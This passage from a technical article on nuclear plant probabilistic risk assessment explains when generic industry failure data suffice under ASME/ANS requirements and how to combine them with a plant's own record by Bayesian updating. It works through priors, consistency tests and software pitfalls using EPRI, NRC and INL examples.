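Suppose the same plant also has two identical valves, either of which is enough to cope with an upset that happens once in 100 years. The generic probability of failure is 0.001 for each valve. Leaving common causes aside, each failure has an FV of 0.0005 and a RAW of 1.5, so neither is significant. If the figure were wrong for only one valve, it would have to be about ten times too low for that valve to be significant. But both valves use the same figure, and if it is 2.1 times too low, each valve's RAW rises to 2.05 and both should have been listed as significant. The RAW test offers much less protection here because a, which it treats as known, includes the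 other valve's failure probability, which is wrong by the same factor.

Small errors can also add up without any single event becoming significant. For example, 200 events in separate scenarios might each have a probability of 0.002 and an FV of 0.001, together making up a fifth of the risk. If their generic values are all a third of the true values, perhaps because the plant maintains its equipment poorly, the true risk is 40 percent higher than the model's estimate. Yet each event's true FV is only about 0.002, and its RAW is still below 2. An analyst could therefore apply the Category II rule correctly without checking the plant's record for any of them.

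Values that are too high make everything else in the model look less important, because both FV and RAW have the total risk in the denominator. For example, an event with a probability of 0.01, an FV of 0.006 and a RAW of 1.6 counts as significant. If an overly pessimistic value elsewhere raises the calculated total by half, the event's FV falls to 0.004 and it no longer counts as significant. The NRC warns that conservative assumptions can bias importance measures in this way.

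The obvious remedy is for the analyst to recalculate the risk after updating the significant events, rank the events again and update any that have newly crossed a threshold. The NRC staff took a similar position on a fire requirement for selecting equipment. A note in the standard treated the requirement as a starting point for an iterative process, and the staff objected that it should represent the end result. By the same reasoning, the list of significant events for DA-D1 ought to come from the finished model rather than the first run on generic data.

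Repetition won't find the 200 small errors, but the analyst could test for their combined effect by multiplying a whole group of generic values by two or three and seeing how much the total changes. The same calculation would help an owner argue that old data do no harm. Fong and Pfefferkorn (2016), in *Seismic PRA Peer Review Findings*, describe such a case for the NRC, adapted from real reviews. Reviewers had found some of a plant's generic data badly dated. The owner replied that minor changes in failure rates would have a negligible effect, and the NRC staff objected that the owner had not defined "minor" or "negligible". The owner could have given a much better answer with a table showing how wrong each rate would have to be before it mattered.

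### How the rule differs by type of parameter

DA-D1's test of significance suits component failures, for which industry and plant records usually both provide useful data. For other parameters, the relative usefulness of the two sources differs, and different rules apply.

| Parameter | When generic data are enough | What the plant's record adds | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component failures | For events that are not significant, under Category II | Failures, demands and hours for every significant event | DA-D1 |
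| Common initiating events, such as reactor trips | Rarely, since the plant has its own history | Events and critical years, with a justified prior | IE-C1, IE-C4 |
| Rare initiating events, such as a large pipe break | Normally | Almost nothing to count | IE-C13 |
| Common-cause factors | Usually, if plant experience does not contradict them | A check, and an update where there is evidence | DA-D5, DA-D6 |
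| Maintenance unavailability | Mainly for events that are not significant | Hours out of service, often enough on their own | DA-D1 |
| Repair during an accident | Only as a supplement when the plant's own repairs are too few | Every relevant repair | DA-C15, DA-D9 |

#### Initiating events

NukeWorker paraphrases IE-C1 as requiring initiating event frequencies to account for both generic and plant-specific data, and the paraphrase includes no exemption for events that contribute little to the risk. IE-C4 covers how the two kinds of data are combined and, according to EPRI, requires analysts in every Capability Category to justify their choice of prior. That is stricter than DA-D1, which lets a Category I analyst leave most component data generic.

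The stricter rule makes sense for reactor trips and similar upsets. A PRA has far fewer initiating events than component failures, and doubling an initiating event's frequency doubles the risk from every scenario that begins with it. Plants also keep good records of trips, so the evidence is usually easy to find.

For rare events, however, IE-C13 directs the analyst to industry data, again in NukeWorker's paraphrase. The Idaho National Laboratory (INL), which develops risk models for the NRC, gives an average frequency for a large pipe break in a boiling water reactor of 0.00000678 per reactor-critical year, or about once in 150,000 such years. The distribution has the same weight as 0.47 breaks in 69,320 years of operation, but these are not literal counts, because INL derived it from a published average and spread.

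A plant that has run for 40 critical years without such a break could update this figure, but the estimate would fall by less than 0.1 percent, so requiring the update would only create paperwork. Generic data are enough here in the sense that the plant's record can't meaningfully improve on them. The generic figure is still very uncertain, with a 95th percentile about 1,400 times its 5th.

Between these extremes, the analyst has to decide whether an event is rare enough for IE-C13. A trial calculation can help. If the plant's record would noticeably change the generic frequency, leaving the record out is hard to justify.

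Some initiating events are themselves equipment failures, such as the loss of an electrical bus, which distributes power around the plant. In the standard's example, the analyst calculates the frequency of this event from the bus's failure rate, as 0.0000001 per hour × 8,760 hours × 0.90 of the year at power, or 0.00079 per year. The NRC cautioned that this assumes the hourly rate is right for a plant at power. If the rate is generic, the initiating event frequency is generic too, even though it came from a model of the plant.

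Fire frequencies rely more on industry data. The NRC says they come from the US nuclear industry where possible, "possibly augmented with plant-specific experience".

#### Common-cause factors

The two-pump example shows that a rule based on significance is hard to apply to common-cause failure. The failure of both pumps from a shared cause is by far the most important pump event in the model. It accounts for 48 percent of the plant's total risk, and its RAW is about 5,000.

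The plant also has the least data on the fraction of failures that share a cause. At the true rate of 0.002, one or the other of the pair should fail to start about once every 20 years. If 3 percent of those failures have a shared cause, one such failure would occur roughly every 700 years. Nearly half of the calculated risk therefore depends on a fraction that cannot be measured from the plant's own record.

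The standard deals with this in two requirements, DA-D5 and DA-D6. Fong and Pfefferkorn reproduce DA-D5's list of four acceptable models for significant common-cause events, which includes the *alpha factor* model. An alpha factor is the fraction of a component group's failure events in which a given number of components fail. An analyst who uses a model outside the list must justify it, for example with evidence of a peer review. For Categories I and II, DA-D6 allows generic common-cause probabilities if they are consistent with the plant's experience.

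INL's *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* provides separate generic distributions for failures caused by the component itself, its design, its environment, human action and everything else. It also includes a worked example of a Bayesian update. A plant that has had common cause failures can follow the example to add them, but most plants will have few or none.

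This weakens the logic of Category II somewhat. The rule directs plant-specific effort to the events that matter most, but some of those events have hardly any plant-specific evidence, so a plant can satisfy every requirement and still have a risk estimate that depends mostly on other plants' failures.

#### Maintenance unavailability

For unavailability, the plant's own record matters most. How long a pump is out of service depends on the owner's maintenance schedule, staffing and stock of spare parts, and out-of-service hours accumulate every year even if nothing breaks. If a pump is out for 80 hours in a year of continuous operation, its unavailability is about 0.009, nearly three times the 0.0032 chance that it fails when called on.

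Industry averages for maintenance unavailability are a poor guide to a particular plant because they reflect other owners' maintenance schedules. A few years of the plant's own records may well be enough to use DA-D1's exception and leave the generic data out. The NRC does use industry averages in its own models of US plants, and it published maintenance unavailabilities alongside its failure rates in NUREG/CR-6928.

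A plant's own record may be preferable to the generic average even when it contains very little data. EPRI's *Public/Internal Events*, a catalogue of PRA methods, includes one that the utility Dominion uses when there are too few data for its usual statistical method to give a mean. Dominion divides the time out of service by the total exposure time.

#### Repair during an accident

A risk assessment takes credit for repair when it assumes that a crew might fix a failed component in time. This assumption lowers the calculated risk, so weak evidence for it makes the plant look safer than it is.

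The ASME/ANS wording of DA-C15 required the analyst to identify cases of plant-specific "or" industry experience with repairs. The NRC staff saw that an analyst could read this as permission to ignore the plant's own repairs and use the industry's. They changed the text so that the analyst starts with the plant's experience and adds applicable industry experience when the plant's is insufficient. Unlike the change to DA-D1, this one is a qualification, which means the staff had a technical concern.

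The two-pump plant's three-year record contains one repair of a failure to start, on pump A's breaker, and pump A still did not start in a test two days later. The repair therefore took more than two days, and an analyst can't estimate from this single case how often a crew would succeed within four hours. But it would be wrong to discard it and use only the industry's successes.

The staff also found that DA-C15 required analysts to collect repair data but didn't specify what to calculate from them. The staff added requirement DA-D9, which applies in all three categories. For each component that the model allows crews to repair, the analyst must estimate the probability that crews fail to repair it in time to prevent core damage, with separate estimates for different accident sequences.

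The chance that a repair fails depends heavily on the time available. Suppose repairs take 12 hours on average and the chance that one is still unfinished after t hours is e^(−t/12). The crew would then fail to finish in time in 85 percent of fast accidents that leave two hours, and in 14 percent of slow ones that leave 24 hours. A single repair probability for both would be badly wrong for at least one of them.

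The NRC was already cautious about repair in 2004. A trial version of the guide that year accepted credit for repair in the analysis of large early releases only if plant conditions did not prevent the work and there were records of actual repairs (actuarial data) from which to estimate the chance of failure. The 2020 revision explains that there is no commonly used method for analysing repair apart from using such data.

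### When the application needs a different standard of data

Category II is usually enough, but some applications need less and others need more. Fong and Pfefferkorn describe an application from a plant that had not listed its significant basic events, because its results were spread over several files, and so met only Category I of the requirement to document them. The owner argued that this did not affect the application, since anyone could work out the contributors from the files, and the NRC staff accepted the explanation. A plant without such a list would still have trouble showing that it met Category II of DA-D1, which applies to those events.

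FV and RAW are not enough when the application changes which events matter. They describe the plant in its average condition, and an owner often wants to use the PRA to study a different one.

The two identical valves show how far the ranking can shift. In the base model each has an FV of 0.0005, so Category II lets the analyst use the generic failure probability of 0.001. The owner then asks for permission to keep one valve out of service for two weeks while the reactor runs. The plant would depend on the other valve alone during that time, and that valve's FV would rise to about 0.33. About a third of the risk in those two weeks would therefore depend on a figure that nobody has compared with the plant's own record.

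The extra probability of core damage over the two weeks is about 0.4 in a million. If the limit for approval were one in a million, the request would pass. But if this plant's valves fail at three times the generic rate, the true figure is about 1.15 in a million, and the request should fail even though the base model met Category II throughout.

The NRC considers a change in a PRA's risk results significant when it could change a decision, and that definition fits this situation better than fixed thresholds do. An analyst can apply the same test to data by asking how far each generic value would have to move before the decision changed. In this example, the decision would change if the remaining valve's generic failure probability were only about 2.6 times too low, so it is worth searching the plant's records before submitting the request.

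## Combining generic and plant data by Bayes' theorem

The analyst at the two-pump plant still has to combine one failure in 90 demands with a pooled industry rate of 0.002. A Bayesian update raises or lowers the probability of each possible failure rate according to how well that rate predicts the plant's record.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that pumps fail to start with probability 0.001 at nine plants in ten and 0.011 at the tenth, for an average of 0.002. Before seeing a plant's record, the analyst gives it a one-in-ten chance of being a bad plant. The record shows exactly one failure in 90 demands, which has a probability of about 8 percent at a good plant and 37 percent at a bad one. Multiplying by the share of plants of each kind gives 0.9 × 0.082 = 0.074 for good plants and 0.1 × 0.370 = 0.037 for bad ones. Bad plants account for a third of the total, so the chance that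 this plant is bad rises to one in three, and its estimated failure probability rises from 0.002 to 0.0043.

The nine-to-one split is the prior, and the 8 and 37 percent are the *likelihood*, the probability of the plant's record at each possible failure rate. A real update works the same way, except that the failure rate can take any value, so the prior is a smooth curve instead of a split between two kinds of plant.

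### The update rules

For failures over time, the usual prior is a *gamma distribution*. Its density at a failure rate λ is proportional to λ^(α−1) × e^(−βλ), and its mean is α/β. Under the Poisson model, the likelihood of x failures in T hours is proportional to λ^x × e^(−λT). The product of the two is proportional to λ^(α+x−1) × e^(−(β+T)λ), which is another gamma distribution. The whole update therefore comes down to two additions:

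new α = α + x

new β = β + T

new mean = (α + x) / (β + T)

For failures per demand, the usual prior is a *beta distribution*, with a density proportional to p^(α−1) × (1−p)^(β−1). Combining it with x failures in n demands under the binomial model gives another beta distribution:

new α = α + x

new β = β + n − x

new mean = (α + x) / (α + β + n)

Statisticians call a prior *conjugate* when the posterior belongs to the same family of distributions as the prior. Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates*, the web page for the NRC's generic data, gives its results in these two forms, so an analyst can do most updates by hand.

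The parameters also have a simple interpretation. A gamma prior carries the same weight as a record of α failures in β hours, and a beta prior the same weight as α failures and β successes, or α + β demands. These are equivalent amounts of evidence and need not be whole numbers or match anyone's count of real failures. (Analysts who use Microsoft Excel have to be careful, because its gamma functions take 1/β where the NRC's tables give β.)

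In EPRI's circulating water pump example, the generic evidence amounts to 1.655 failures in 364,900 hours, or 4.5 per million hours. The plant had one failure in 130,000 hours, or 7.7 per million. Adding the failures and the hours gives 2.655 failures in 494,900 hours, or 5.4 per million. The plant supplied 26 percent of the combined hours, so the estimate moves 26 percent of the way from the generic rate to the plant's own.

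Because the update rules only involve addition, an analyst who updates every year gets the same answer as one who updates once after ten years, as long as both count each year's record exactly once.

### Two records with no failures

An aftercooler cools the air that leaves a compressor. In a worked example from EPRI, the prior for an aftercooler break or rupture is equivalent to 1.63 failures in 1,368,987 hours. The plant has had no ruptures in 87,451 hours, about ten years of continuous use.

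Prior mean: 1.63 / 1,368,987 = 1.19 per million hours

Posterior mean: (1.63 + 0) / (1,368,987 + 87,451) = 1.12 per million hours

The estimate falls by 6 percent. A single rupture in the same period would have raised it by 52 percent, to 1.81 per million hours.

EPRI plots the plant's record as if it contained a third of a failure, to get a mean for the graph, but warns that the update itself should use zero. An analyst who used a third of a failure in the update would raise the aftercooler's estimated rupture rate by 13 percent, to 1.35 per million hours, after ten years without a rupture. An informative prior already keeps the estimate above zero, so the update doesn't need a fraction of a failure.

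An example of failure on demand can use current industry data. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021) gives a beta distribution for the probability that a standby turbine-driven pump fails to start, with α = 1.26, β = 235 and a mean of 0.0053. Suppose a plant has one such pump, tests it monthly and has never seen it fail to start.

| Failure-free demands | Years of monthly tests | Posterior mean | Change from the generic mean |
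|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0053 | none |
| 60 | 5 | 0.0043 | −20% |
| 120 | 10 | 0.0035 | −34% |
| 236 | about 20 | 0.0027 | −50% |

The mean halves after 236 failure-free demands because the prior has the same weight as 236 demands (1.26 + 235). Adding the plant's record doubles the denominator of the mean from 236 to 472 and leaves the numerator at 1.26. The same holds for any gamma or beta prior, so the analyst can see in advance how much failure-free experience would noticeably change an estimate.

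Substantially changing a generic estimate can take far more data than a plant will ever collect. For an emergency diesel generator's failure to start, Ma and colleagues give α = 23.8 and β = 10,700. With these values, the 236 failure-free demands that halve the pump's estimated failure probability would lower the generator's by only 2 percent.

### Why a prior weighs less than the industry's record

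Ma and colleagues derived the turbine-driven pump's prior from 105 failures in 22,512 demands, yet it has the weight of only 1.26 failures. These data help estimate the industry average, but the prior has to describe how far an individual plant may lie from that average, and more data from other plants cannot remove that uncertainty.

A larger α means that plants differ less relative to the mean. The standard deviation of a gamma distribution is the mean divided by √α, and this is nearly true of a beta distribution when probabilities are small. The standard deviation between plants is therefore 89 percent of the mean when α is 1.26, and about 20 percent for the diesel, whose α is 23.8. Diesels at different plants apparently perform much more alike, so the industry average is a better guide to any one of them.

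DA-D1 lets the analyst choose either a prior that represents the variability in industry data or a *noninformative* one, like the Jeffreys prior. To build the first kind, an analyst needs the separate records of many plants, because a pooled total doesn't show how they differ. EPRI describes two approaches. *Empirical Bayes* fits a distribution directly to the plants' data with classical statistics. *Two-stage Bayes* starts from a noninformative distribution, updates it with the industry's data and uses the result as the prior for the plant. In the simplest version of empirical Bayes, if failure rates across plants have mean m and variance v, a gamma prior with α = m²/v and β = m/v has the same mean and variance.

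The two-pump plant shows what is at stake in this choice. All three of these invented priors have a mean of 0.002.

| Spread between plants, as a share of the mean | Weight of the prior | Estimate after 1 failure in 90 demands |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 48 failures in 24,000 demands | 0.0020 |
| 71% | 2 failures in 1,000 demands | 0.0028 |
| 141% | 0.5 failures in 250 demands | 0.0044 |

The first row uses the pooled industry record as the prior, which treats the hundred plants as almost identical. If the plants differ as much as in the last row, the estimate from the pooled prior is less than half the correct one.

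Some published priors are of this pooled kind. When empirical Bayes gives no result, or one with an implausibly wide spread, Ma and colleagues pool the whole industry's record and add half a failure. Their prior for an air-operated valve's failure to open is equivalent to 50.5 failures in 166,000 demands. Updating it with a plant's record of 5 failures in 1,000 demands, about 16 times the average rate, would raise the estimate by only 9 percent. Analysts should be wary of such a prior because it describes how precisely the industry average is known, not the variability that DA-D1 requires. Ma and colleagues recommend checking any of their distributions for consistency with the plant's data before updating it.

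The NRC changed its tables to fix the opposite problem, priors that were too wide. NUREG/CR-6928 used very wide distributions for some components, partly so that a plant's own data would easily outweigh them. Later editions dropped these distributions because they made the core damage frequency in the NRC's own models excessively uncertain. That suits the NRC, which mainly uses the tables for those models, but plant analysts are left with priors that respond more slowly to their data. A wide prior with α = 0.5 and the turbine-driven pump's mean would have a weight of 94 demands, so 94 failure-free starts, rather than 236, would halve the mean.

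Whichever prior the analyst picks, DA-E2 requires a documented rationale in every Capability Category.

### When a noninformative prior misleads

For demands, the Jeffreys prior is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.5, so x failures in n demands give an estimate of (x + 0.5) / (n + 1). For hourly rates, it is a gamma distribution with α = 0.5 and β = 0, so x failures in t hours give (x + 0.5) / t.

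With plenty of data, the added half hardly matters. Twenty failures in 1,000 demands give an estimate of 0.0205 instead of 0.0200. EPRI recommends noninformative priors when the plant has extensive data, because building a better prior would be wasted effort, or when there is no consensus on what the prior should be.

The Jeffreys prior is a problem for reliable equipment with little exposure. If there are no failures, the estimate is 0.5/t, which depends only on the exposure time t. For the aftercooler, with 87,451 hours of exposure, the estimate is 5.7 ruptures per million hours, five times the result with the industry prior. After only one year of operation, it would have been 57 per million hours, 48 times the generic mean. The plant would need about 48 years without a rupture to bring the estimate down to the generic mean.

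Check valves are a more extreme case. Ma and colleagues record no failures to open in 44,791 demands across the US industry, which gives a failure probability of 0.000011 even with the Jeffreys prior. A plant that applied the same formula to 100 failure-free demands of its own would get 0.005, which is more than 400 times as high and implausible given the industry's record.

EPRI therefore advises against a noninformative prior when evidence is sparse. For equipment that dominates the risk, it prefers an informative prior even if the only information is experts' judgement of the upper and lower bounds. The *constrained noninformative prior* is a compromise that keeps the generic mean but spreads the uncertainty widely around it. It suits an analyst who has a generic figure but doubts that it fully applies to the plant. The wide distributions that the NRC dropped were a simplified version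 of this prior.

### Rebuilding a prior from its error factor

Many older sources give the mean and *error factor* of a *lognormal distribution* instead of α and β. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the failure rate follows a bell curve. The error factor is the 95th percentile divided by the median. A lognormal prior is not conjugate, so the analyst has to compute the posterior numerically.

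*Improved Bayesian Update Method for Components Failure Rates* (Ayoub, Ariu and Nusbaumer) describes work at the Leibstadt nuclear plant in Switzerland, where staff found that a standard integration function in MATLAB, a widely used mathematics program, sometimes gave very wrong posteriors. Their replacement first finds the peak of the posterior and then concentrates the calculation around it.

Other analysts avoid the integration by replacing the lognormal prior with a gamma or beta distribution that has the same mean and variance. CAFTA, EPRI's own risk assessment software, does this automatically. The replacement can change the posterior mean. One of Ayoub and colleagues' test cases has a lognormal prior with a mean of 0.137 per million hours and an error factor of 4.1, and a plant record of 9 failures in 4.34 million hours. They calculate an exact posterior mean of 1.28 per million hours.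 The matching gamma prior would give about 0.90, because its thinner upper tail gives less probability to such high rates.

A worse mistake is to make the conversion when there was no need for one. The NRC's tables list a mean and an error factor beside each α and β. An analyst used to older sources may enter the mean and error factor, label the prior lognormal and let the software convert it back to a gamma or beta distribution. The result is not the distribution in the table. Matching the variance of a lognormal with error factor EF gives

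α = 1 / (e^(σ²) − 1), where σ = ln(EF) / 1.645.

The next table applies this formula to four of Ma and colleagues' distributions. The last column assumes failure-free plant experience equal to the original prior's weight, which should exactly halve the mean.

| Component and failure mode | Original α | Error factor | Rebuilt α | Fall in the mean with the rebuilt prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel generator fails to start | 23.8 | 1.4 | 23.4 | 50% |
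| Turbine-driven pump fails to start | 1.26 | 3.7 | 1.13 | 53% |
| Normally running chiller fails to start | 0.438 | 10.0 | 0.16 | 73% |
| Motor-driven pump has a large external leak | 0.3 | 18.8 | 0.04 | 87% |

The conversion is harmless for the diesel. For the large leak, the rebuilt prior has about a seventh of its proper weight, and if the plant has had no failures, the updated estimate is roughly a quarter of what it should be. The error therefore matters when α is well below 1, which is typical of rare failures, and especially when the plant has had none, because it then makes the equipment look safer than the evidence supports. If the plant has had a failure, the weakened prior exaggerates the increase in the estimate instead.

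EPRI's remedy is to use the original α and β. It also warns about very skewed priors, those with α below about 0.5. Even when the analyst enters such a prior correctly, a record with no failures may produce unrealistic values at the low end of the posterior, and another form of prior may be better.

### Counting the same failures twice

The plants that supplied the generic data may include the one being modeled. The calculation then counts that plant's failures twice, once in the prior and again in the update. EPRI considers the effect negligible in most cases. For example, the turbine-driven pump data cover 133 pumps, so a plant with one of those pumps supplied about 1 percent of the record.

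The exception is a small population. Ma and colleagues list 6 failures to start in 6,362 demands for hydroelectric generators that back up a plant's power supply, all from two machines. If one plant owned both and updated the resulting prior with the same data, the mean would hardly change, from 0.00102 to 0.00098. But α would rise from 6.5 to 12.5, which would shrink the standard deviation from 39 to 28 percent of the mean. The analyst would be claiming twice as much evidence as was collected, and a reviewer who checked only the mean would not notice.

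The simplest way to avoid counting the same data twice is to compare dates. The generic data in the 2021 tables mostly run from 2006 to 2020, so a plant record that starts in January 2021 cannot overlap with them. An overlap can arise when the analyst adopts new tables. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Reactor Operational Experience Results and Databases*, the next update was due around 2026, with data through 2025. A plant record from 2021 to 2025 is new evidence when combined with the current priors, but the updated priors would already include it. Where the overlap matters and the dates can't be separated, an analyst with access to the underlying records could remove the plant's own failures and demands from the generic data and refit the prior.

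The same error can occur without any industry data. An analyst also counts the older years twice by using the last update's posterior as the new prior and then adding the plant's full history instead of only the years since that update.

### What DA-D3 requires the analyst to report

Under Category II, DA-D3 requires a mean and a statistical representation of the uncertainty interval for the parameters of significant basic events. Analysts usually give the 5th and 95th percentiles. According to Ayoub and colleagues, the Swiss regulator similarly requires the mean and percentiles.

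A Bayesian update provides both. The aftercooler's 90 percent interval moves from 0.16–3.02 per million hours to 0.15–2.84. After 236 failure-free demands, the turbine-driven pump's interval moves from 0.0005–0.0147 to about 0.0002–0.0074. Both intervals narrow in absolute terms, but the upper end remains about 19 times the lower end for the aftercooler and 32 times for the pump. Since relative uncertainty depends on α, and only failures add to α, a record without failures lowers the estimate without making it proportionally more precise. One failure in those 236 demands would have left the pump's mean close to its original value, at 0.0048, but cut the standard deviation from 89 to 67 percent of the mean.

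Most risk software can't directly use numerical posteriors, which are lists of points, so Ayoub and colleagues fit a standard distribution to them. They first matched the mean and median, but the 95th percentile sometimes came out slightly too low, so they switched to matching the mean and the 95th percentile.

The interval around the mean can change the calculated risk. Suppose a scenario requires two turbine-driven pumps to independently fail to start, and both use the same generic estimate. Squaring the mean gives 0.0053 × 0.0053, or 0.000028. But if the true failure probability is higher than the estimate, it is higher for both pumps. Squaring gives these high values more weight, so the chance that both fail, averaged over the whole distribution, is 0.000051, about 80 percent more. Risk analysts call this the *state-of-knowledge correlation*. For two components that share an estimate,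 it multiplies the result by roughly 1 + 1/α, which adds 4 percent for a pair of diesels and more than quadruples the figure when α is 0.3.

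## Checking that the generic data and the plant's record agree

Bayes' theorem will combine any prior with any record, even if the two contradict each other. With a gamma or beta prior, the result is usually a smooth curve with one peak between the two sources, so the analyst can't detect a conflict from its shape.

Supporting requirement DA-D4 therefore has analysts who aim for Category II check that the posterior is reasonable, given how much evidence the prior and the plant's record each carry. EPRI lists these checks:

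- Look for inconsistencies between the prior and the plant's record.
- Plot the posterior and find the cause of any second peak or odd shape.
- If the software divides the prior into bins, confirm that the posterior has not collapsed into one of them.
- Judge whether the mean, and the whole range of values, make sense.
- Question a prior so narrow that even a lot of plant data hardly moves it.
- Question a noninformative prior when the plant has few data.

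The simplified prior with two kinds of plant shows how a posterior can collapse. It allowed only two failure probabilities, 0.001 and 0.011. If a plant had 20 failures in 90 demands, a rate of 0.22, the update would make it practically certain that the true value was 0.011, because the prior contains nothing higher.

Under a similar requirement for initiating events, IE-C12, the analyst compares the results with generic sources and explains any differences. The NRC staff added NUREG/CR-6928 as an example of an acceptable source.

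### How surprising is the plant's record?

The main statistical check asks how likely the plant's record would be if the prior were right. For a known failure rate λ, the Poisson model gives the probability of k failures in T hours as e^(−λT) × (λT)^k / k!. Since the analyst doesn't know λ, the calculation averages this probability over the prior. For a gamma prior with parameters α and β, the average is

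P(k) = Γ(α + k) / (k! × Γ(α)) × (T / (β + T))^k × (β / (β + T))^α

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Statisticians call this the *negative binomial distribution*. It is easiest to calculate one term at a time:

P(0) = (β / (β + T))^α

P(k + 1) = P(k) × (α + k) / (k + 1) × T / (β + T)

If the plant has had more failures than the prior predicts, the analyst adds up the probabilities of that many failures or more. If it has had fewer, the analyst adds up the probabilities of that many or fewer. EPRI, which takes the test from an NRC handbook, treats a result below 0.05 as strong evidence that the generic data and the plant's record are inconsistent. For failures per demand, an equivalent formula uses the beta distribution.

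The two-pump plant's record passes this check. Under each of the three priors compared earlier, the chance of at least one failure in its 90 demands is 14 to 16 percent. If the analyst had counted pump A's late start as a second failure, the relevant figure would have been the chance of at least two failures, which is only 1.5 to 3 percent, and the check would have flagged a conflict under all three priors. A mistake in classifying one event can therefore make the plant's record appear to conflict with the generic data.

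The test also detects conflicts between the prior and the plant's data that may not show in the posterior mean. With the air-operated valve's pooled prior, 5 failures in 1,000 demands raised the estimate by only 9 percent, so an analyst who looked only at the mean would see nothing odd. But under that prior, the probability of five or more failures is about 0.00002.

### A relief valve that opens on its own

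EPRI gives an example of a serious conflict involving a relief valve that opens when it should stay closed. The prior is equivalent to 0.35 failures in 2,896,627 hours, or 0.12 per million hours. The plant has recorded 5 failures in 913,133 hours, or 5.5 per million, which is 45 times the generic rate.

EPRI compares the two on a graph. The formula above puts a number on the disagreement:

| Failures in 913,133 hours | Probability under the prior |
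|---|---|
| 0 | 0.909 |
| 1 | 0.076 |
| 2 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.0023 |
| 4 | 0.0005 |
| 5 or more | 0.0001 |

The plant's record would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of occurring if the prior described its valves. Two failures would have been enough to suggest that the prior didn't fit them.

The update still produces an estimate, (0.35 + 5) / (2,896,627 + 913,133), or 1.4 failures per million hours, but it fits neither source. It is nearly twelve times the generic rate and well above the prior's 95th percentile of 0.53. It is also about a quarter of the plant's own rate, and if it were the true rate, the plant would have had only about a 1 percent chance of seeing five or more failures.

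It also depends heavily on the mathematical form of the prior. Replacing the gamma distribution with a lognormal that has the same mean and variance raises the posterior mean to about 2.6 per million hours, because the lognormal has a thicker upper tail. The choice of distribution matters much less when the prior and the data agree.

| Method | Failures per million hours |
|---|---|
| Generic data alone | 0.12 |
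| Update with the gamma prior | 1.4 |
| Update with the matching lognormal prior | 2.6 |
| Plant data alone, with the Jeffreys prior | 6.0 |

These estimates differ by a factor of 50, and statistics alone can't show which is right. EPRI advises investigating whether the plant's valves and the generic ones belong to the same population, and considering using one estimate instead of combining them.

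The investigation should start with the definitions, because the generic source may draw the component boundary differently from the plant, or the plant may have counted leaks as openings. EPRI recommends bringing together the systems analyst, the data analyst and whoever reports the plant's failures to the industry database. Plotting the failures on a timeline can reveal a run of early failures in new equipment.

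If the records are correct, the analyst may find a reason to split the group. Suppose the plant has ten of these valves with equal hours, and four of the five failures came from one valve installed next to a vibrating pipe. The other nine have 1 failure in about 822,000 hours. That record passes the test at 0.08, and an ordinary update gives a rate of 0.36 failures per million hours. The tenth valve has 4 failures in about 91,000 hours, and an update with the Jeffreys prior gives a rate of 49 per million hours. The model then needs separate basic events for the tenth valve and the other nine.

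If all ten valves are failing at similar rates, splitting the group won't help. The analyst could look for a generic source that covers equipment in similar conditions, or choose a prior that allows for higher rates. With five failures on record, using the plant's data alone is also defensible. Using the generic data alone would be much harder to defend, because it would ignore those failures.

Sometimes a conflict has little effect on the answer. In another of EPRI's examples, from outside the nuclear industry, a pump's prior was equivalent to 0.35 failures in 17,805 hours and its record was 35 failures in 456,567 hours. EPRI questions whether to combine them, since the observed rate is about four times the generic one. But this prior carries so little weight that the posterior, at 75 failures per million hours, is almost the same as the plant's own rate of 77. The formal test gives a probability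 of between 6 and 7 percent, which is not quite low enough to signal a conflict.

### One bad system out of seven

The same test can compare one part of a plant's record with the rest, to see whether they belong in one group. EPRI's example is a component that appears in seven systems. System 4 had 6 failures to run in 2,000 hours. The other six systems had 4 failures in a combined 9,650 hours, and four of those systems had none.

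The generic prior is equivalent to 1.5 failures in 1,160 hours. Updating it with the six better systems gives 5.5 failures in 10,810 hours. EPRI tests how well this updated distribution predicts system 4's record, reports a probability of 0.0017, and concludes that the distribution is unsuitable for system 4. The same test with the original generic prior gives 0.065, which EPRI considers too weak as evidence to rule out using that prior.

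Both conclusions hold, but both probabilities are wrong. EPRI's equation is the negative binomial formula given above, and working it through by hand gives different results:

| What the analyst tests system 4 against | EPRI's result | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| The generic prior updated with the other six systems | 0.0017 | 0.0024 |
| The generic prior alone | 0.065 | 0.13 |

EPRI used Microsoft Excel's NEGBINOMDIST function, which drops the fractional part of α, so it calculated with 5 instead of 5.5 and with 1 instead of 1.5. A smaller α lowers the expected number of failures, which makes a high count look more surprising than it is.

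One more failure in system 4 would have changed the second conclusion. With seven failures in 2,000 hours, the function gives about 0.04, which falsely signals a conflict, when the correct figure is about 0.085. For unusually good records, the error can instead hide a conflict. The function would cut the relief valve's α of 0.35 to zero and return an error message, which an analyst would at least notice. The term-by-term formula avoids the problem and needs only multiplication.

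The first result also needs care because the analyst picked out system 4 for looking worst, and the worst of seven systems will always look somewhat unusual. A rough and cautious correction is to multiply the probability by seven. This gives 0.017, which is still below 0.05, so there is still a case for treating system 4 separately.

Its effect on the estimates is substantial:

| Group | Failures per 1,000 hours, after updating the generic prior |
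|---|---|
| All seven systems together | 0.90 |
| The six better systems | 0.51 |
| System 4 | 2.4 |

The six better systems also fit the generic prior, which gives a probability of 0.24 for four or fewer failures. The prior is wide enough to include both good and bad systems, so it is consistent with each group even though the groups are not consistent with each other. An analyst who checked each group only against the generic data would have found no reason to separate them.

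### When two programs give different answers

With a lognormal prior, the result of the update can also depend on the software. Lin and Johnson (2016), in *Discrepancy in the Results Generated from Bayesian Update of Lognormal Distributions*, compared two common methods. The RISKMAN program divides the prior into bins and updates the probability of each bin. CAFTA first converts the prior to a gamma or beta distribution.

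In three cases, the binned method gave posterior means 47, 87 and 373 percent higher than CAFTA's gamma method. The largest gap was for a gas turbine's failure to run. The prior had a mean of 0.00848 per hour and an error factor of 11, and the plant had no failures in 493 hours. The binned method gave a posterior mean of 0.00125 per hour, and the gamma method gave 0.00026.

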